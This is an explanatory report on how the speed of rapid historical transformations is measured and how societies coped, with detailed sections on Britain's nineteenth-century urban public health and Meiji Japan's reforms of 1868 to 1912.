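# Rapid Transformations in History and How Societies Coped with Them

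## How the speed of a society's transformation is measured

A rapid transformation is a change, within years or a few decades, in how most people in a country earn their living, where they live and what their government does for them. Examples include Britain's factory towns, Japan after 1868, the Soviet Union of the 1930s and South Korea since 1960. People who expect very fast change in the coming decades look to such episodes for guidance, but they can learn from them only if the episodes are comparable. Speed can be measured by growth rates, shares of workers in each sector, death rates or the dates of new laws, and the same episodes often rank differently depending on the measure.

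### Income per person and its doubling time

Most comparisons start from GDP per capita, the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year divided by its population. To compare countries and centuries, economists convert it into international dollars, a hypothetical currency that adjusts for inflation and differences in the cost of living. The standard long-run series is the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the British economist Angus Maddison at the University of Groningen. Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* describes the latest release, which covers 169 countries and runs to 2022.

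A growth rate is hard to picture, so this comparison mostly uses the doubling time, the years a quantity takes to double at a given rate. If income grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it has grown by a factor of (1 + g)^t, and it has doubled when that factor equals 2. Solving for t gives:

t = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

A quantity that grows 0.6 percent a year doubles in about 116 years (ln 2 / ln 1.006). At 2 percent it doubles in 35 years, and at 7 percent in a little over 10. The rule of 70, given in a Macmillan textbook, approximates the doubling time by dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent. Hardly anyone lives to see a doubling at 0.6 percent, while a person sees about four in a working life at 7 percent.

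An average growth rate can also be calculated from the total change over a period. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012) estimate in *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* that Soviet income per person rose 80 percent between 1928 and 1940. The twelfth root of 1.8 is 1.050, so income grew by an average of 5 percent a year, a pace at which it doubles in about 14 years. By comparison, Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014) found in *GDP per capita since 1820* that average world income rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010. That is 1.2 percent a year, or a doubling every 57 years.

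An average growth rate does not show how the pace of change varied over a period. *Constant GDP per capita for the Republic of Korea*, a table from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the World Bank's yearly figures for South Korea from 1960. GDP per capita had doubled by 1971, and it doubled again by 1981, 1989, 2000 and 2022. Those doublings took 11, 10, 8, 11 and 22 years.

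Income per person counts what a country produces, regardless of who receives it or what it is for. A tank adds as much as bread of the same price. A state that pushes resources into heavy industry can therefore raise income per person while households eat less, as the Soviet Union did. Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate that, compared with a continued tsarist economy, the harm to people over 1928–1940 was equivalent to losing 27 percent of their consumption. A famine that killed 7 million people, by their figure, happened in the same twelve years as the 80 percent rise. Deaths on that scale also raise the average by shrinking the population that output is divided by. Income per person also leaves out hours of work. Some of the early wage gains in industrial Britain came from longer days, but an income figure counts them as pure improvement.

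### What the growth consists of

Two countries can grow equally fast for different reasons, and the reasons affect how long the growth lasts. Growth accounting is the method for separating them. Economists take the growth of capital (machines, buildings, roads) and the growth of labour, weight each by its share in production, and subtract both from the growth of output. What remains is the growth of total factor productivity, or TFP: output growth that more labour or more capital does not explain. In symbols, with α as the weight on capital:

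TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

Cheremukhin and colleagues use a weight of 0.3 on capital and 0.7 on labour for Russian industry. In a hypothetical economy with those weights, output grows 5 percent a year, capital 10 percent and the workforce 2 percent. Investment in capital then contributes 3 percentage points of the output growth and labour contributes 1.4, which leaves 0.6 points for growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

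The Soviet economy somewhat fits this pattern. Outside farming, both the level and growth of its TFP in 1936–1940 were below the tsarist values, so the 5 percent came from building capital and moving peasants into factories, a move each peasant can make only once. But TFP is calculated as a remainder, so it includes any errors in the figures for output, capital and labour, along with real improvements in technique.

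Economists also distinguish catch-up growth, which comes from adopting technology and organization that already exist elsewhere, from frontier growth, which comes from technology that no society has used before. They usually use the United States to represent the frontier. According to *The Facts of Economic Growth*, income per person there has grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year for nearly 150 years, doubling every 35 years. Catch-up growth can be much faster. Tupy, of the libertarian Cato Institute, puts Chinese income per person at $1,583 in 1978 and $12,320 in 2016, an increase that he says took France 130 years.

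### Farms and towns

Structural transformation is the movement of workers and output from farming to industry and services. The simplest way to measure its speed is the time it takes for the share of workers in farming to halve. In the Soviet Union, that share fell 20 points, from 74 percent in 1928 to 54 percent in 1940. At that pace it would have taken about 22 years to halve, compared with 14 years for income to double. The Soviet transformation therefore looks slower when measured by farming's share of workers than by income.

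The share of people who live in towns usually moves along with it. About 16 percent of Americans lived in an urban area in 1861, and nearly 40 percent did by 1900, according to *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, a background paper for the United Nations by Vickers and Ziebarth (2019). Farm machinery pushed Americans off the land as much as factory jobs drew them to towns. Neither share shows which of these caused people to move, or whether they moved by choice.

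Counts of workers are less reliable than they look. Russian peasants also did seasonal industrial jobs, and Cheremukhin and colleagues assume that farm workers spent a tenth of their time on them. Women's work on peasant farms often went uncounted, so a woman who took a factory job could seem to join the workforce for the first time. Shares also have limits that income does not. A share can halve from 74 percent to 37, which moves more than a third of a country's workers, or from 4 percent to 2, which hardly anyone notices.

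### Two kinds of lag

People often judge speed by the length of a delay. One such delay is the adoption lag, the years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. It is a clear measure when both dates are known, but the first use may be one machine in one workshop. The technology spreads later, and its effect on the whole economy becomes visible later still.

Vickers and Ziebarth looked at how much later. They reviewed three technological revolutions and in each found decades between the breakthrough and faster aggregate growth:

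- In Britain, where they date the Industrial Revolution from 1770, steam power added little to growth before 1830. That is some six decades. Real wages did not rise until perhaps the middle of the century.
- The inventions behind electricity and the combustion engine go back to the late nineteenth century, but rapid productivity growth based on them began in the United States only in the 1920s and 1930s. The fastest came between 1940 and 1970.
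- Computers spread through the 1970s and 1980s, which were the worst decades for American productivity growth in the twentieth century. Productivity in the industry that included computer-making rose nearly 12 percent a year from 1979 to 1987 while the economy as a whole slowed. A recovery followed in the 1990s and then faded.

Vickers and Ziebarth explain the delay by arguing that a new technology needs other investments before it brings large gains. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they rebuilt the shop floor around the motors. Cars needed roads, and the suburbs that cars made possible needed zoning codes. This explanation is persuasive for steam and electricity, which did eventually bring gains, but less so for computers. Vickers and Ziebarth take seriously the economist Robert Gordon's view that the computer revolution is over and was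 a disappointment compared with the earlier two. If the lag can be any length, slow growth can never count as evidence against a technology. The safe conclusion is that none of the three technologies produced fast aggregate growth within its first two decades, and that computers may never have done so on the scale people expected.

An institutional lag is the number of years between when a society recognizes a harm and when an institution begins to reduce it. It comes closest to measuring how well a society responds, but it is the hardest measure to date because people disagree about when a harm became known and when a law began to work. Sometimes the lag has no end. A British commission reported in detail on wasteful coal burning in 1871 and pointed to cheap improvements, yet Vickers and Ziebarth count coal smoke among the British government's failures. In other cases the institution already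 exists, and a lag measured only from new laws would miss its response. England had required its parishes to tax themselves for poor relief since 1601, two centuries before the factories. Vickers and Ziebarth call this kind of relief a passive response because it expanded without anyone deciding that it should.

A population's attitudes can change through cohort replacement, in which younger people replace older ones without any individual changing their mind. This kind of change can go no faster than one generation replaces another.

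### Survival, and the tests of coping

Life expectancy is the average number of years a newborn would live if the death rates of a given year lasted throughout their life. It reflects harms that income leaves out, such as famine, epidemics and contaminated water. Because it is a national average, it can hide high death rates in cities when the countryside is healthier. It can also rebound within a few years of a catastrophe, which can obscure how many people died. Excess deaths, the number of deaths above normal, are a better measure of a short disaster.

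Speed and coping are separate questions, and a society can be fast and cope badly. Coping here means the result on four tests:

1. Deaths: how many people died who would otherwise have lived.
2. The living standards of those who lose by the change, such as handloom weavers or peasants whose grain the state took, during the change and not only at the end of it.
3. Political order and rights: whether the government kept the peace, and whether it did so by consent or by prison camps.
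4. Institutional lag.

A good score on one of these tests does not make up for a bad score on another. A country that scores well on order because it locks up its critics still scores badly on rights, and adding the scores into one number would hide that.

The results depend heavily on state capacity, a government's ability to tax, administer and carry out its decisions. Vickers and Ziebarth extend the idea beyond taxation. They argue that the British Parliament's great advantage was that it could rearrange property rights, to build turnpike roads or enclose fields, without this leading to general confiscation. Two types of state recur among the cases. A developmental state directs credit and protection to industry on condition that it produces results. A rentier state is funded by resource income and has little need to tax its people's work.

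### What would have happened anyway

All the measures so far compare a country with its own past. Judging the effect of a policy or event requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it. Researchers have to construct the counterfactual because they can't observe it, and their conclusions depend heavily on how they do so.

Cheremukhin and colleagues built their counterfactual from the tsarist economy of 1885–1913. They measured its productivity growth and the barriers that kept workers and capital in agriculture, projected the averages forward, and ran them through a model with Russia's actual population. Compared with that path, Stalin's policies look very harmful up to 1940. People born in 1940 would have gained in the long run if industrial productivity had returned to its tsarist growth rate after that year, but lost if it had continued its trend of the late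 1930s. These projections assume a future without the Second World War, so no data can check them.

Another country can also serve as the counterfactual. Russian income per person was about the same as Japan's in 1913 and again in 1940, which suggests that the Five-Year Plans did not put Russia ahead of a country without them. But Japan differed from Russia in many other ways, and a comparison with only one country is weak evidence.

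### The episodes side by side

The table gives the growth of income per person, the resulting doubling time, and income as a share of the American level. The rows for Britain and for Japan before 1913 use the Maddison Project's 2020 figures, and those for 1950–1973 use Angus Maddison's own older series. The income shares for South Korea and China also come from the 2020 figures, for the nearest years available.

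| Episode | Years | Growth a year | Years to double | Share of US income per person | Growth figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1800–1870 | 0.8% | 87 | 131% to 121% | Maddison Project |
| Japan | 1870–1913 | 1.0% | 69 | 33% to 24% | Maddison Project |
| Soviet Union | 1928–1940 | 5.0% | 14 | about a third in both 1913 and 1940 | Cheremukhin and colleagues |
| Western Europe (12 countries) | 1950–1973 | 3.9% | 18 | 52% to 73% | Maddison |
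| Japan | 1950–1973 | 8.1% | 9 | 20% to 69% | Maddison |
| South Korea | 1960–1990 | 7.7% | 9 | 9% to 48% (1960 to 1995) | FRED |
| China | 1978–2016 | 5.5% | 13 | 6% to 24% (1973 to 2018) | Tupy |
| United States, for comparison | nearly 150 years | 2.0% | 35 | 100% | *The Facts of Economic Growth* |

Income per person doubled fastest in postwar Japan and South Korea, followed by China and the Soviet Union at similar speeds, with Western Europe slower. The order changes if speed is measured by how far a society caught up with the United States. Western Europe then ranks ahead of China, having gained 21 percentage points in 23 years, compared with China's 18 in 45. The Soviet Union made no gain, since its income per person was the same share of the American level in 1940 as in 1913. Japan under the Meiji emperor (1868–1912), the textbook case of rapid change, fell further behind. Its schools,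 law and army changed quickly, but income per person does not measure those changes.

Ranking by size changes the order again. Tooze's *Chartbook 450 modern growth surges* compares whole economies by their contribution to world growth. Between the American civil war and the First World War, the United States accounted for about 30 percent of world growth, which totaled only $2.3 trillion. Japan accounted for just over 10 percent of the $34 trillion added between the early 1950s and 1990. The Japanese surge was therefore nearly five times as large as the American one in dollars, but only about a third as large as a share of world growth.

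Some episodes do not belong in such a table. A doubling time assumes that growth continues at the same rate, so it is of little use for the American war economy of 1940–1945, which ended with the war. In an oil state, income per person can double just because the price of oil did. Change brought by vaccines is more naturally measured in months.

### Where the comparisons go wrong

The measured speed of a transformation depends on the start and end dates, which are easy to choose badly. freerangestats.info's *Long term economic growth rates* (2026) shows that economists usually calculate a long-run annual rate by dividing the last value by the first, taking the nth root for a period of n years, and subtracting one. The values in between don't affect the result. South Korean income dipped in 1980, so its growth to 1989 was 7.6 percent a year measured from 1979 but 8.8 percent measured from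 1980. Choosing a bad year as the starting point can therefore inflate the rate.

Growth looks faster when it is measured from a year in which war had depressed income. Soviet income per person was slightly lower in 1929 than in 1913, on the Maddison Project's 2020 figures, because of a world war, a revolution and a civil war. It grew 5.7 percent a year from 1929 to 1937, but only 1.8 percent a year from 1913 to 1937. Critics of the Soviet record have long argued that much of the surge was a return to the old trend. Japan's income doubled in nine years after 1950, but the doubling time is about 17 years if measured from 1937. Economists who search the data for growth accelerations use a rule to separate them from recoveries. Growth must be at least 3.5 percent a year for at least eight years, and at least two points faster than before, and income must end above its earlier peak. The Soviet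 and Japanese surges both meet these conditions, so they were more than recovery, though how much more has to be judged case by case.

The measured speed also depends on which statistics are used. Historians broadly trust Soviet figures for quantities but not for prices, so Cheremukhin and colleagues value Soviet output at 1913 prices. Production of machine tools rose twentyfold while farm output fell, so using prices from a year when machines were expensive makes growth over the same decade look faster. The censuses are worse, because the authorities left most of the 1937 census unpublished and the 1939 one is unreliable. For China, the Macmillan textbook puts growth at 7 percent a year or slightly more for several decades, while Tupy's figures imply 5.5 percent. Over 38 years, growth of 7 percent a year produces a thirteenfold rise and 5.5 percent an eightfold one. Our World in Data's *GDP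 per capita*, which documents the Maddison series, explains that the Maddison project now uses a reconstruction of Chinese growth by the economist Harry Wu, whose rates are generally lower than the official ones.

Honest figures can be nearly as uncertain. No official statistics fully cover income before 1900, so researchers infer much of it from wages and the size of towns. An early income series may therefore partly reflect urbanization, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. Revisions can also be large. Maddison's older figures show Japanese income growing 1.5 percent a year from 1870 to 1913, which implies a doubling time of 47 years, while the 2020 figures imply 69 years. According to Our World in Data, the Maddison Project also joins two sets of international prices by adding a constant to each country's growth in every year from 1990 to 2011, so its rates for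 those years will not match a country's own accounts. Differences of a few years in the table above mean very little, and only the gaps between 9, 35 and 87 years are reliable.

The last problem is that writers choose episodes such as Meiji Japan and South Korea because they succeeded. Successes alone are not enough to tell which policies mattered, since countries that failed may have tried the same ones. Tupy concludes from China's rise that poor countries "just need the right policies". He may be right, but China's rise alone does not establish it. Similarly, a study of only the Gulf's winners would greatly overestimate the benefits of oil, because Venezuela's income per person was higher in 1960 than in 2018, and Iraq's fell by about two thirds between 1973 and 1995.

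Data availability also affects which societies researchers study. Vickers and Ziebarth say they concentrate on rich countries partly because Western records are easier to find, and partly because many poor countries have not yet had an industrial revolution. They also remark that none of the successes were "foreordained", which matters when drawing lessons from the countries that succeeded.

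## Britain's industrial towns and the late arrival of public health, 1830 to 1900

Between 1800 and 1870 Britain's towns grew several times faster than its income per person. Liverpool grew from about 80,000 people at the first census in 1801 to 493,000 in 1871, doubling every 27 years on average, though part of the gain came from a wider boundary. By 1851 more than half the people of England and Wales lived in settlements of at least 2,500, and by the 1890s about 80 percent did (Davenport 2020, *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*), a level no country had reached before.

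### Why the towns were deadly

Death rates had long been higher in towns than in the countryside, a gap that historians call the urban penalty. Crowding explains part of it. In a village, a disease such as measles disappears for years once too few people are left who have not had it. In a large town, births and newcomers keep it circulating, so children catch it younger, when it is more likely to kill them. The historian Robert Woods argued that death rates would therefore tend to rise as towns grew, even if housing and food stayed the same.

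Contaminated water also contributed to the towns' high death rates. Privies drained into cesspits and heaps of waste, which leaked into the wells and rivers that supplied drinking water, spreading typhoid, cholera and infant diarrhoea. Cholera, which reached Britain in 1831, caused the most alarm but had little effect on population size. The 1849 epidemic killed more than 5 in every 1,000 inhabitants of Hull, Leeds, Liverpool and Wolverhampton, but almost none in Birmingham.

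Few towns had an authority that could deal with the waste. A sewer has to carry waste out of a whole district, so no single landlord gains much by building one, and some authority has to tax everyone who benefits. Manchester had no elected council until 1838. The Municipal Corporations Act of 1835 set up elected councils in the older boroughs and gave them control of markets, policing and street lighting, but not drains.

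A newborn in England and Wales could expect to live about 41 years at the death rates of 1838–1854. Szreter and Mooney (1998), in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*, estimated that the figure was 29 or 30 years in towns of more than 100,000 people in the 1830s and 1840s. They concluded that conditions in the fast-growing northern towns worsened greatly after the 1820s. Szreter blamed local politics, arguing that councils kept taxes low and neglected housing, vaccination and drains.

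### The dispute over the 1830s and 1840s

Davenport accepts that the towns were unhealthy but doubts that industrial growth caused a sudden crisis. The estimate for the 1830s came only from Glasgow's burial records, and the one for the 1840s from official life tables for Liverpool and Manchester. Liverpool's table used the deaths of a single year. Manchester's covered only the most urban parts of its registration district, while the later figures covered the whole district. Davenport recalculated both towns for 1838–1844 on a consistent basis:

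| Life expectancy at birth | 1838–44 | 1861–70 | 1871–80 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 27 | 25 | 28 | 30 |
| Manchester | 28 | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| Average of seven large towns | 33 | 33 | 35 | 39 |

According to these figures, the large towns were about as unhealthy in the 1860s as around 1840, so the poor health around 1840 was not a temporary crisis. No comparable figures exist for the large English towns before 1838.

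Davenport found that deaths among children aged one to four rose in the 1830s in the countryside as well as in towns. In the isolated Devon parish of Morchard Bishop, 48 of every 1,000 one-year-olds died before their fifth birthday in 1825–1837, compared with 86 in the wider district in 1838–1844. Young children's deaths also increased in Stockholm, which was barely growing, and in rural Sweden. Davenport attributes much of the increase to scarlet fever, which seems to have become more lethal around 1830 and milder again after about 1870. It caused 13 to 15 percent of deaths at ages one to four in England and Wales between 1851 and 1880, but only 2 percent in the 1890s.

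Szreter and Mooney (2021), in *Scarlet fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends*, called Davenport's evidence "frail and inconclusive". Davenport repeated her case in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*, and the dispute remains unsettled. Her own figures give her critics some support, since scarlet fever caused only about 7 percent of deaths at these ages in Manchester in 1830–1844, and removing those deaths would not undo a large rise. She acknowledges that the records are too thin to measure the disease's full contribution. Her critics have a harder time explaining why the rise spread to villages, which makes bad town government an unlikely cause of the whole increase.

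The dispute is about whether the towns became less healthy. All sides accept that people in Liverpool lived some 14 years less than the national average. Life expectancy had been lower than in these industrial towns in early and mid-eighteenth-century London, at perhaps 18 to 22 years. National life expectancy stagnated from about 1820 until the 1870s, and migration into the towns could by itself have held the average down. If life expectancy were 45 in the countryside and 33 in the towns, for example, a rise in the towns' share of the population from 30 to 50 percent would lower the average from about 41 to 39 without any place becoming less healthy.

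### Engels' pause

Higher pay could have compensated workers for some of this, but their pay seems to have risen little for decades. Allen (2005), in *Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income*, estimated that between 1800 and 1840 output per worker rose 37 percent and the rate of profit doubled, while wages adjusted for prices stagnated. His *Engels' pause* (2009) named the episode after Friedrich Engels, who described these conditions in *The Condition of the Working Class in England in 1844*. After mid-century, wages grew in line with output per worker, and the division of income between wages and profits stabilized.

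In Allen's explanation, new machines increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners of capital did most of the saving, so their higher profits paid for more machines and buildings. Wages began to keep up only once there was much more capital per worker.

Whether real wages paused before the middle of the century depends on the wage series. Charles Feinstein's series, from 1998, shows very modest gains for working families in that period, while Gregory Clark's, from 2005, shows considerably larger ones. They differ mainly because they use different cost-of-living indexes. Allen's figures are closer to Feinstein's. Economists compare wages with the prices of bread and rent to find out whether families lived better, but with the prices of what the workers made to find out whether employers kept more of the gains. Because manufactured goods were getting cheaper relative to food,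 wages can stagnate on the first comparison and rise on the second.

There may also have been little growth to share. The subtitle of *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* presents the two explanations as a choice, "Productivity Paradox or Pro-Rich Growth?" Allen's 37 percent is only 0.8 percent a year, so slow output growth was at least part of the reason wages did so badly. Stagnant wages for a generation or more are still well supported, but the claim that profits took nearly all the gains is less secure.

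### From Chadwick's report to the Act of 1875

Edwin Chadwick, a civil servant who helped administer poor relief, published his *Report on the Sanitary Condition of the Labouring Population of Great Britain* in 1842. He reported that the average age at death in Liverpool was 35 among the gentry and professional families and 15 among labourers. An average age at death exaggerates the danger in a town with many young children, but the gap between the classes was hard to dismiss. Chadwick also argued to taxpayers that drains would save money on poor relief, because disease left widows and orphans whom the parish had to support. He proposed to pipe water into every house and use it to flush waste through narrow sewers.

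Britain had no model to copy, whereas Chinese cities after 1978 could install systems that engineers had understood for a century. Chadwick shared most doctors' belief that the smell of rotting waste caused disease. London's authorities acted on this belief by flushing cesspools into the Thames, from which several companies drew the city's drinking water.

The Public Health Act of 1848 allowed towns to set up a local board of health, which could tax, borrow up to a year's assessable value of the town's property and pledge local taxes for 30 years. A tenth of the ratepayers (people who paid the local property tax) could petition for a board. Most towns could choose not to have one, because the central government could impose a board only where the death rate was very high. Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2008), in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise*, note that an Act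 of 1858 made it harder to set up a board, because a meeting of ratepayers now had to approve it.

London had its own authority, the Metropolitan Board of Works. The engineer Joseph Bazalgette had drawn up a plan for new sewers, but the Board and the government argued for two years over the cost and where the sewers should empty. In the hot summer of 1858 the stench of the Thames reached Parliament, which within weeks let the Board borrow £3 million and levy a tax to repay it. Bazalgette's sewers ran parallel to the river and carried the waste to outlets downstream of the city. When cholera returned in 1866, most of the Londoners it killed lived in the East End, where the new system was not yet in use.

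Elsewhere, councils did not have to take full charge of health in their boroughs until the Public Health Act of 1875, 33 years after Chadwick's report. An Act of 1872 had already turned local boards into sanitary authorities, often run by the town council. Many towns were still spending little on public health in the mid-1880s.

### The ratepayers' vote

Much of the delay came from restrictions on voting. The 1835 Act gave the council vote to male householders who had lived in the borough and paid rates for two and a half years. The rules excluded lodgers, people who moved often, anyone who had recently received poor relief, and many tenants whose landlords paid the rates for them. In a sample of about 75 boroughs, 29 percent of adult men were on the register in 1852. Councillors were unpaid and met during working hours, so few working men could serve.

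Central government grants were small, so towns paid for sewers mainly through the rates, a tax on local property. The voters were largely the people who paid this tax. A shopkeeper with a decent house would pay for pipes that did the most good in streets where few people could vote. Candidates who wanted to keep the rates down, known as "economists", fought "sanitarists" for control of the councils.

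Research gives two opposite answers on whether giving poorer people the vote produced more sewers. Aidt and colleagues compared the spending of up to 75 boroughs in 1868, 1871 and 1886 with the share of men who could vote, which ranged from 11 to 82 percent in 1865. They found that extending the vote reduced spending where fewer than 40 percent of men had it and increased spending above that level. In their account, a rich elite was willing to pay for sanitation, but the lower middle class, once it got the vote, was not.

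Chapman's *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England* (2024) uses annual accounts from 150 towns between 1867 and 1900, controlling for lasting differences between towns and for changes common to all of them. Spending was highest when about half the adult men could vote. Where the electorate was wider, spending was lower by up to 25 percent of the median. Chapman argues that poor households needed the money for food more than they needed drains.

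Chapman then looked at the national reforms of 1869–1878, which cut the residence requirement and secured the vote for tenants who paid through their landlords. Taxes and spending grew more slowly in towns where the reforms raised the share of poor voters than in towns where they did not. This is better evidence than a comparison of boroughs at a few dates, because the towns did not choose the reforms. He also reran the earlier analysis and attributes the disagreement to his larger data set.

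Neither study covers the years before 1867, when the delay was longest. If Chapman's curve also held then, the boroughs of 1852 had too few voters, and giving the middle class the vote would have brought more sewers. That agrees with Lizzeri and Persico's argument in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage* that a broader electorate moved British politicians away from favours for a few and towards programmes with wide benefits. On Chapman's evidence, this was true only until the electorate reached a certain size.

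### Cheap loans and municipal water

One year's local taxes could not cover a reservoir or a sewer network, so towns had to borrow, and the cost also depended on interest rates. In the 1870s the central government's Public Works Loan Board lent at 3.5 percent, which was below the market rate. Its loans paid for almost half of what local boards of health spent on water and sewers between 1872 and 1876. The Treasury then became worried about the debt, and in 1879 it raised the rate on longer loans to as much as 4.25 percent. A £100,000 limit on borrowing applied until 1897.

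Chapman studied how much borrowing costs mattered in *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales* (2022). In 1887 a town at the high end of the range paid 4.7 percent interest and one at the low end paid 3.5 percent, a difference of £1,200 a year on a £100,000 loan. Large towns could get a private Act of Parliament and sell bonds, while small ones depended on the Board. Market rates fell in the 1890s, and new rules let any urban council issue bonds. Annual lending to councils rose from £4 million in 1887 to £18 million in 1903.

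Towns with a greater need for sewers might also have found it easier or harder to borrow, which would distort a simple comparison. Chapman therefore compared towns by how much they had previously borrowed from the Board. Private lenders worried that the government would be repaid first if a town defaulted, so towns with old government loans benefited less when market rates fell. These towns invested less in the 1890s, and Chapman concludes that lower interest rates explain a substantial part of the surge in investment. Parliament could have brought the surge forward by keeping its own loans cheap.

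Councils also borrowed to buy out private water companies, taking over more than 100 by 1907. The share of towns with loans for water rose from 40 percent in 1885 to 55 percent in 1903, and the share with loans for sewers rose from 64 to 80 percent. Some towns without a water loan had a private supply, so the water figures understate how many had piped water.

### Whether the pipes saved lives, and how long it took

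The medical historian Thomas McKeown argued that better food did more than sanitation to reduce deaths after 1850, because most of the reduction was in deaths from airborne diseases such as tuberculosis. Chapman (2018), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861-1900*, tested this on some 630 registration districts over four decades. He measured investment by towns' outstanding loans per head. In the raw data, towns that invested more had more deaths, because unhealthy towns had more reason to build. When he compared each district with itself over time and removed changes common to all districts, he found that investment reduced deaths and accounted for about 30 percent of the decline.

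That figure may be too low if towns invested because deaths were rising or expected to rise. Chapman therefore made a second estimate from the previous decade's investment, which gave 45 to 60 percent. He admits that this method is open to question, since old spending could affect current deaths in other ways, so the first estimate of 30 percent is safer. Two checks support his findings. Investment had no visible effect on deaths in childbirth or from violence, which sewers should not prevent, and it accounted for roughly all of the decline in cholera, typhoid and diarrhoea after 1871 and up to 30 percent of the decline in airborne disease. Because he removed changes common to all towns, the fading of scarlet fever, which happened everywhere, cannot have produced his result.

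*New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* separates spending on water from spending on sewers and compares it with deaths within the same town boundaries. Sewers were clearly linked to lower death rates after 1880, and the size of the effect depended on how much the town had invested in water. Water spending was linked to fewer deaths among infants and children between 1845 and 1884, but less strongly after that.

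Infant mortality shows no clear improvement. Of every 1,000 babies born in Liverpool, 236 died within a year in 1838–1844 and 223 in the 1890s, while in Birmingham the figure rose from 187 to 200. Poor registration of births makes the early numbers unreliable. Chapman's study of interest rates finds that investment reduced infant deaths after 1887, but it compares towns with one another, so investment could have helped some towns do better than others even if the average hardly improved.

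The institutional lag depends on which event counts as a working institution:

| Event | Date | Years after Chadwick's report |
|---|---|---|
| Towns may set up health boards | 1848 | 6 |
| Parliament funds London's sewers | 1858 | 16 |
| Young children's deaths fall in all the large towns studied | 1870s | about 30 |
| Councils must take charge of sanitation | 1875 | 33 |
| Sewer investment clearly linked to lower death rates | after 1880 | about 40 |
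| More than half of towns have water loans | by 1903 | about 60 |

Milder scarlet fever probably contributed to the improvement of the 1870s, so the best estimate of the delay in towns outside London is about 40 years, or about 50 counting from the first cholera epidemic. Building sewers early did not guarantee longer lives. Liverpool had a sewer system in the 1840s, but its life expectancy was lower in the 1860s than around 1840, partly because so many destitute Irish people had arrived during the famine. Life expectancy in British towns did not catch up with the countryside until the 1930s.

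## Meiji Japan's planned change of institutions, 1868 to 1912

Japan's new government abolished the country's ruling class within nine years of taking power, whereas Britain took 33 years to go from Chadwick's report to a law that made every town council responsible for sanitation. The Tokugawa family had governed Japan since 1603 as shoguns, military rulers who held office in the emperor's name. Under them, hereditary lords called daimyo ruled 250 to 300 domains, each with its own army and taxes. The lords' retainers, the samurai, were warriors by birth who had become salaried officials after two centuries of peace.

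American warships arrived in 1853 to open the country by threat of force. Under treaties signed in 1858, Japan gave up the power to set its own tariffs and to try Westerners in its courts. Many samurai blamed the shogun for giving in. In January 1868 low-ranking samurai from two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, seized power in the name of the emperor Meiji. They won the civil war that followed and ran the country together for half a century. They wanted the treaties revised and an army and industry strong enough to resist the West.

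### The order of the reforms

The new leaders had to abolish the domains early, because a country with more than 250 armies and treasuries could not have a national tax or a national army. They expected the lords to resist, so before the announcement in 1871 they brought troops from the domains of Satsuma, Chōshū and Tosa under the emperor's court. Every lord gave way peacefully. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, attributes this largely to debt. More than three quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, and about a fifth owed more than three years', so many lords were glad to be rid of their debts.

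Conscription and a new land tax followed in 1873. Conscription gave the government soldiers with no loyalty to a lord and removed the reason for having a hereditary warrior class. The land tax, set at 3 percent of assessed value, replaced a share of each year's harvest, so revenue no longer fell when the crop did. Several senior leaders were abroad when conscription became law. They had left in 1871 with the Iwakura Mission, a party of about 100 officials and students who spent two years studying institutions in the United States and Europe. The mission had more influence on later reforms than on these, above all on the constitution, which Japan modeled on Prussia's.

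The government ended the samurai's stipends in 1876, when it had soldiers to face a revolt and a tax to fund itself. It had earlier offered cash to samurai who gave up their stipends voluntarily (Harootunian, 1960, *The Economic Rehabilitation of the Samurai in the Early Meiji Period*). Ending the stipends in 1871 would have been far riskier, because the only army available to put down a samurai revolt consisted of samurai.

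Japan adopted a constitution in 1889 and opened its first parliament in 1890, after the government had carried out the reforms that an assembly might have blocked. In 1867 the last shogun had hoped to keep his influence by sharing power with the other lords in an assembly. Those lords would have had little reason to vote to abolish their own domains.

The plan was looser than this sequence suggests. The government's first state-owned industries failed for lack of capital, and officials turned to promoting exports of tea and silk. Japan built its railways to a narrow British gauge that limited what they could carry, and a leading minister later called this his biggest mistake. Revising the unequal treaties took longest. Atsumi and Bernhofen (2011), in *The effects of the unequal treaties on normative, economic and institutional changes*, date the end of foreigners' legal privileges to an agreement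 with Britain in 1894, and full revision to 1911, 53 years after the treaty of 1858. They attribute these changes to Britain's worry about Russian expansion and Japan's victories over China and Russia, as well as to the reforms.

### Elite redeployment

When the government took over the domains, it also took over their payrolls. Stipends came to more than 30 percent of annual state spending, and they supported about 400,000 samurai households, nearly 5 percent of the population. A government that went on paying them could not afford much else, while one that stopped risked a civil war against people who knew how to fight and govern. Yamada calls the way out of this dilemma elite redeployment and describes it in roughly these steps:

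1. Take away the old elite's power to bargain. The coup and the civil war did this. European monarchs relied on their nobles for money and support, but Japan's emperors had had almost no political ties to the lords for centuries, so the new leaders owed them little.
2. Give the lords a dignified exit. They kept their private wealth and received pensions and titles in a new peerage.
3. Replace a permanent payment with a fixed one. In 1876 the government gave the samurai bonds instead of stipends, with larger sums for higher ranks. Harootunian counts about 311,000 recipients and ¥113 million, or roughly ¥360 each. Most households could not live on the interest.
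4. Hire the capable. By one estimate about 30 percent of former samurai found work in the new state. At first they held nearly 80 percent of public posts, in a much smaller civil service than before. Many others became teachers.
5. Put the lords' money to work. The Fifteenth National Bank, founded in 1877, used it to finance railways and textile mills. Japan needed the capital because the government feared foreign control and barred private industry from taking foreign investment.
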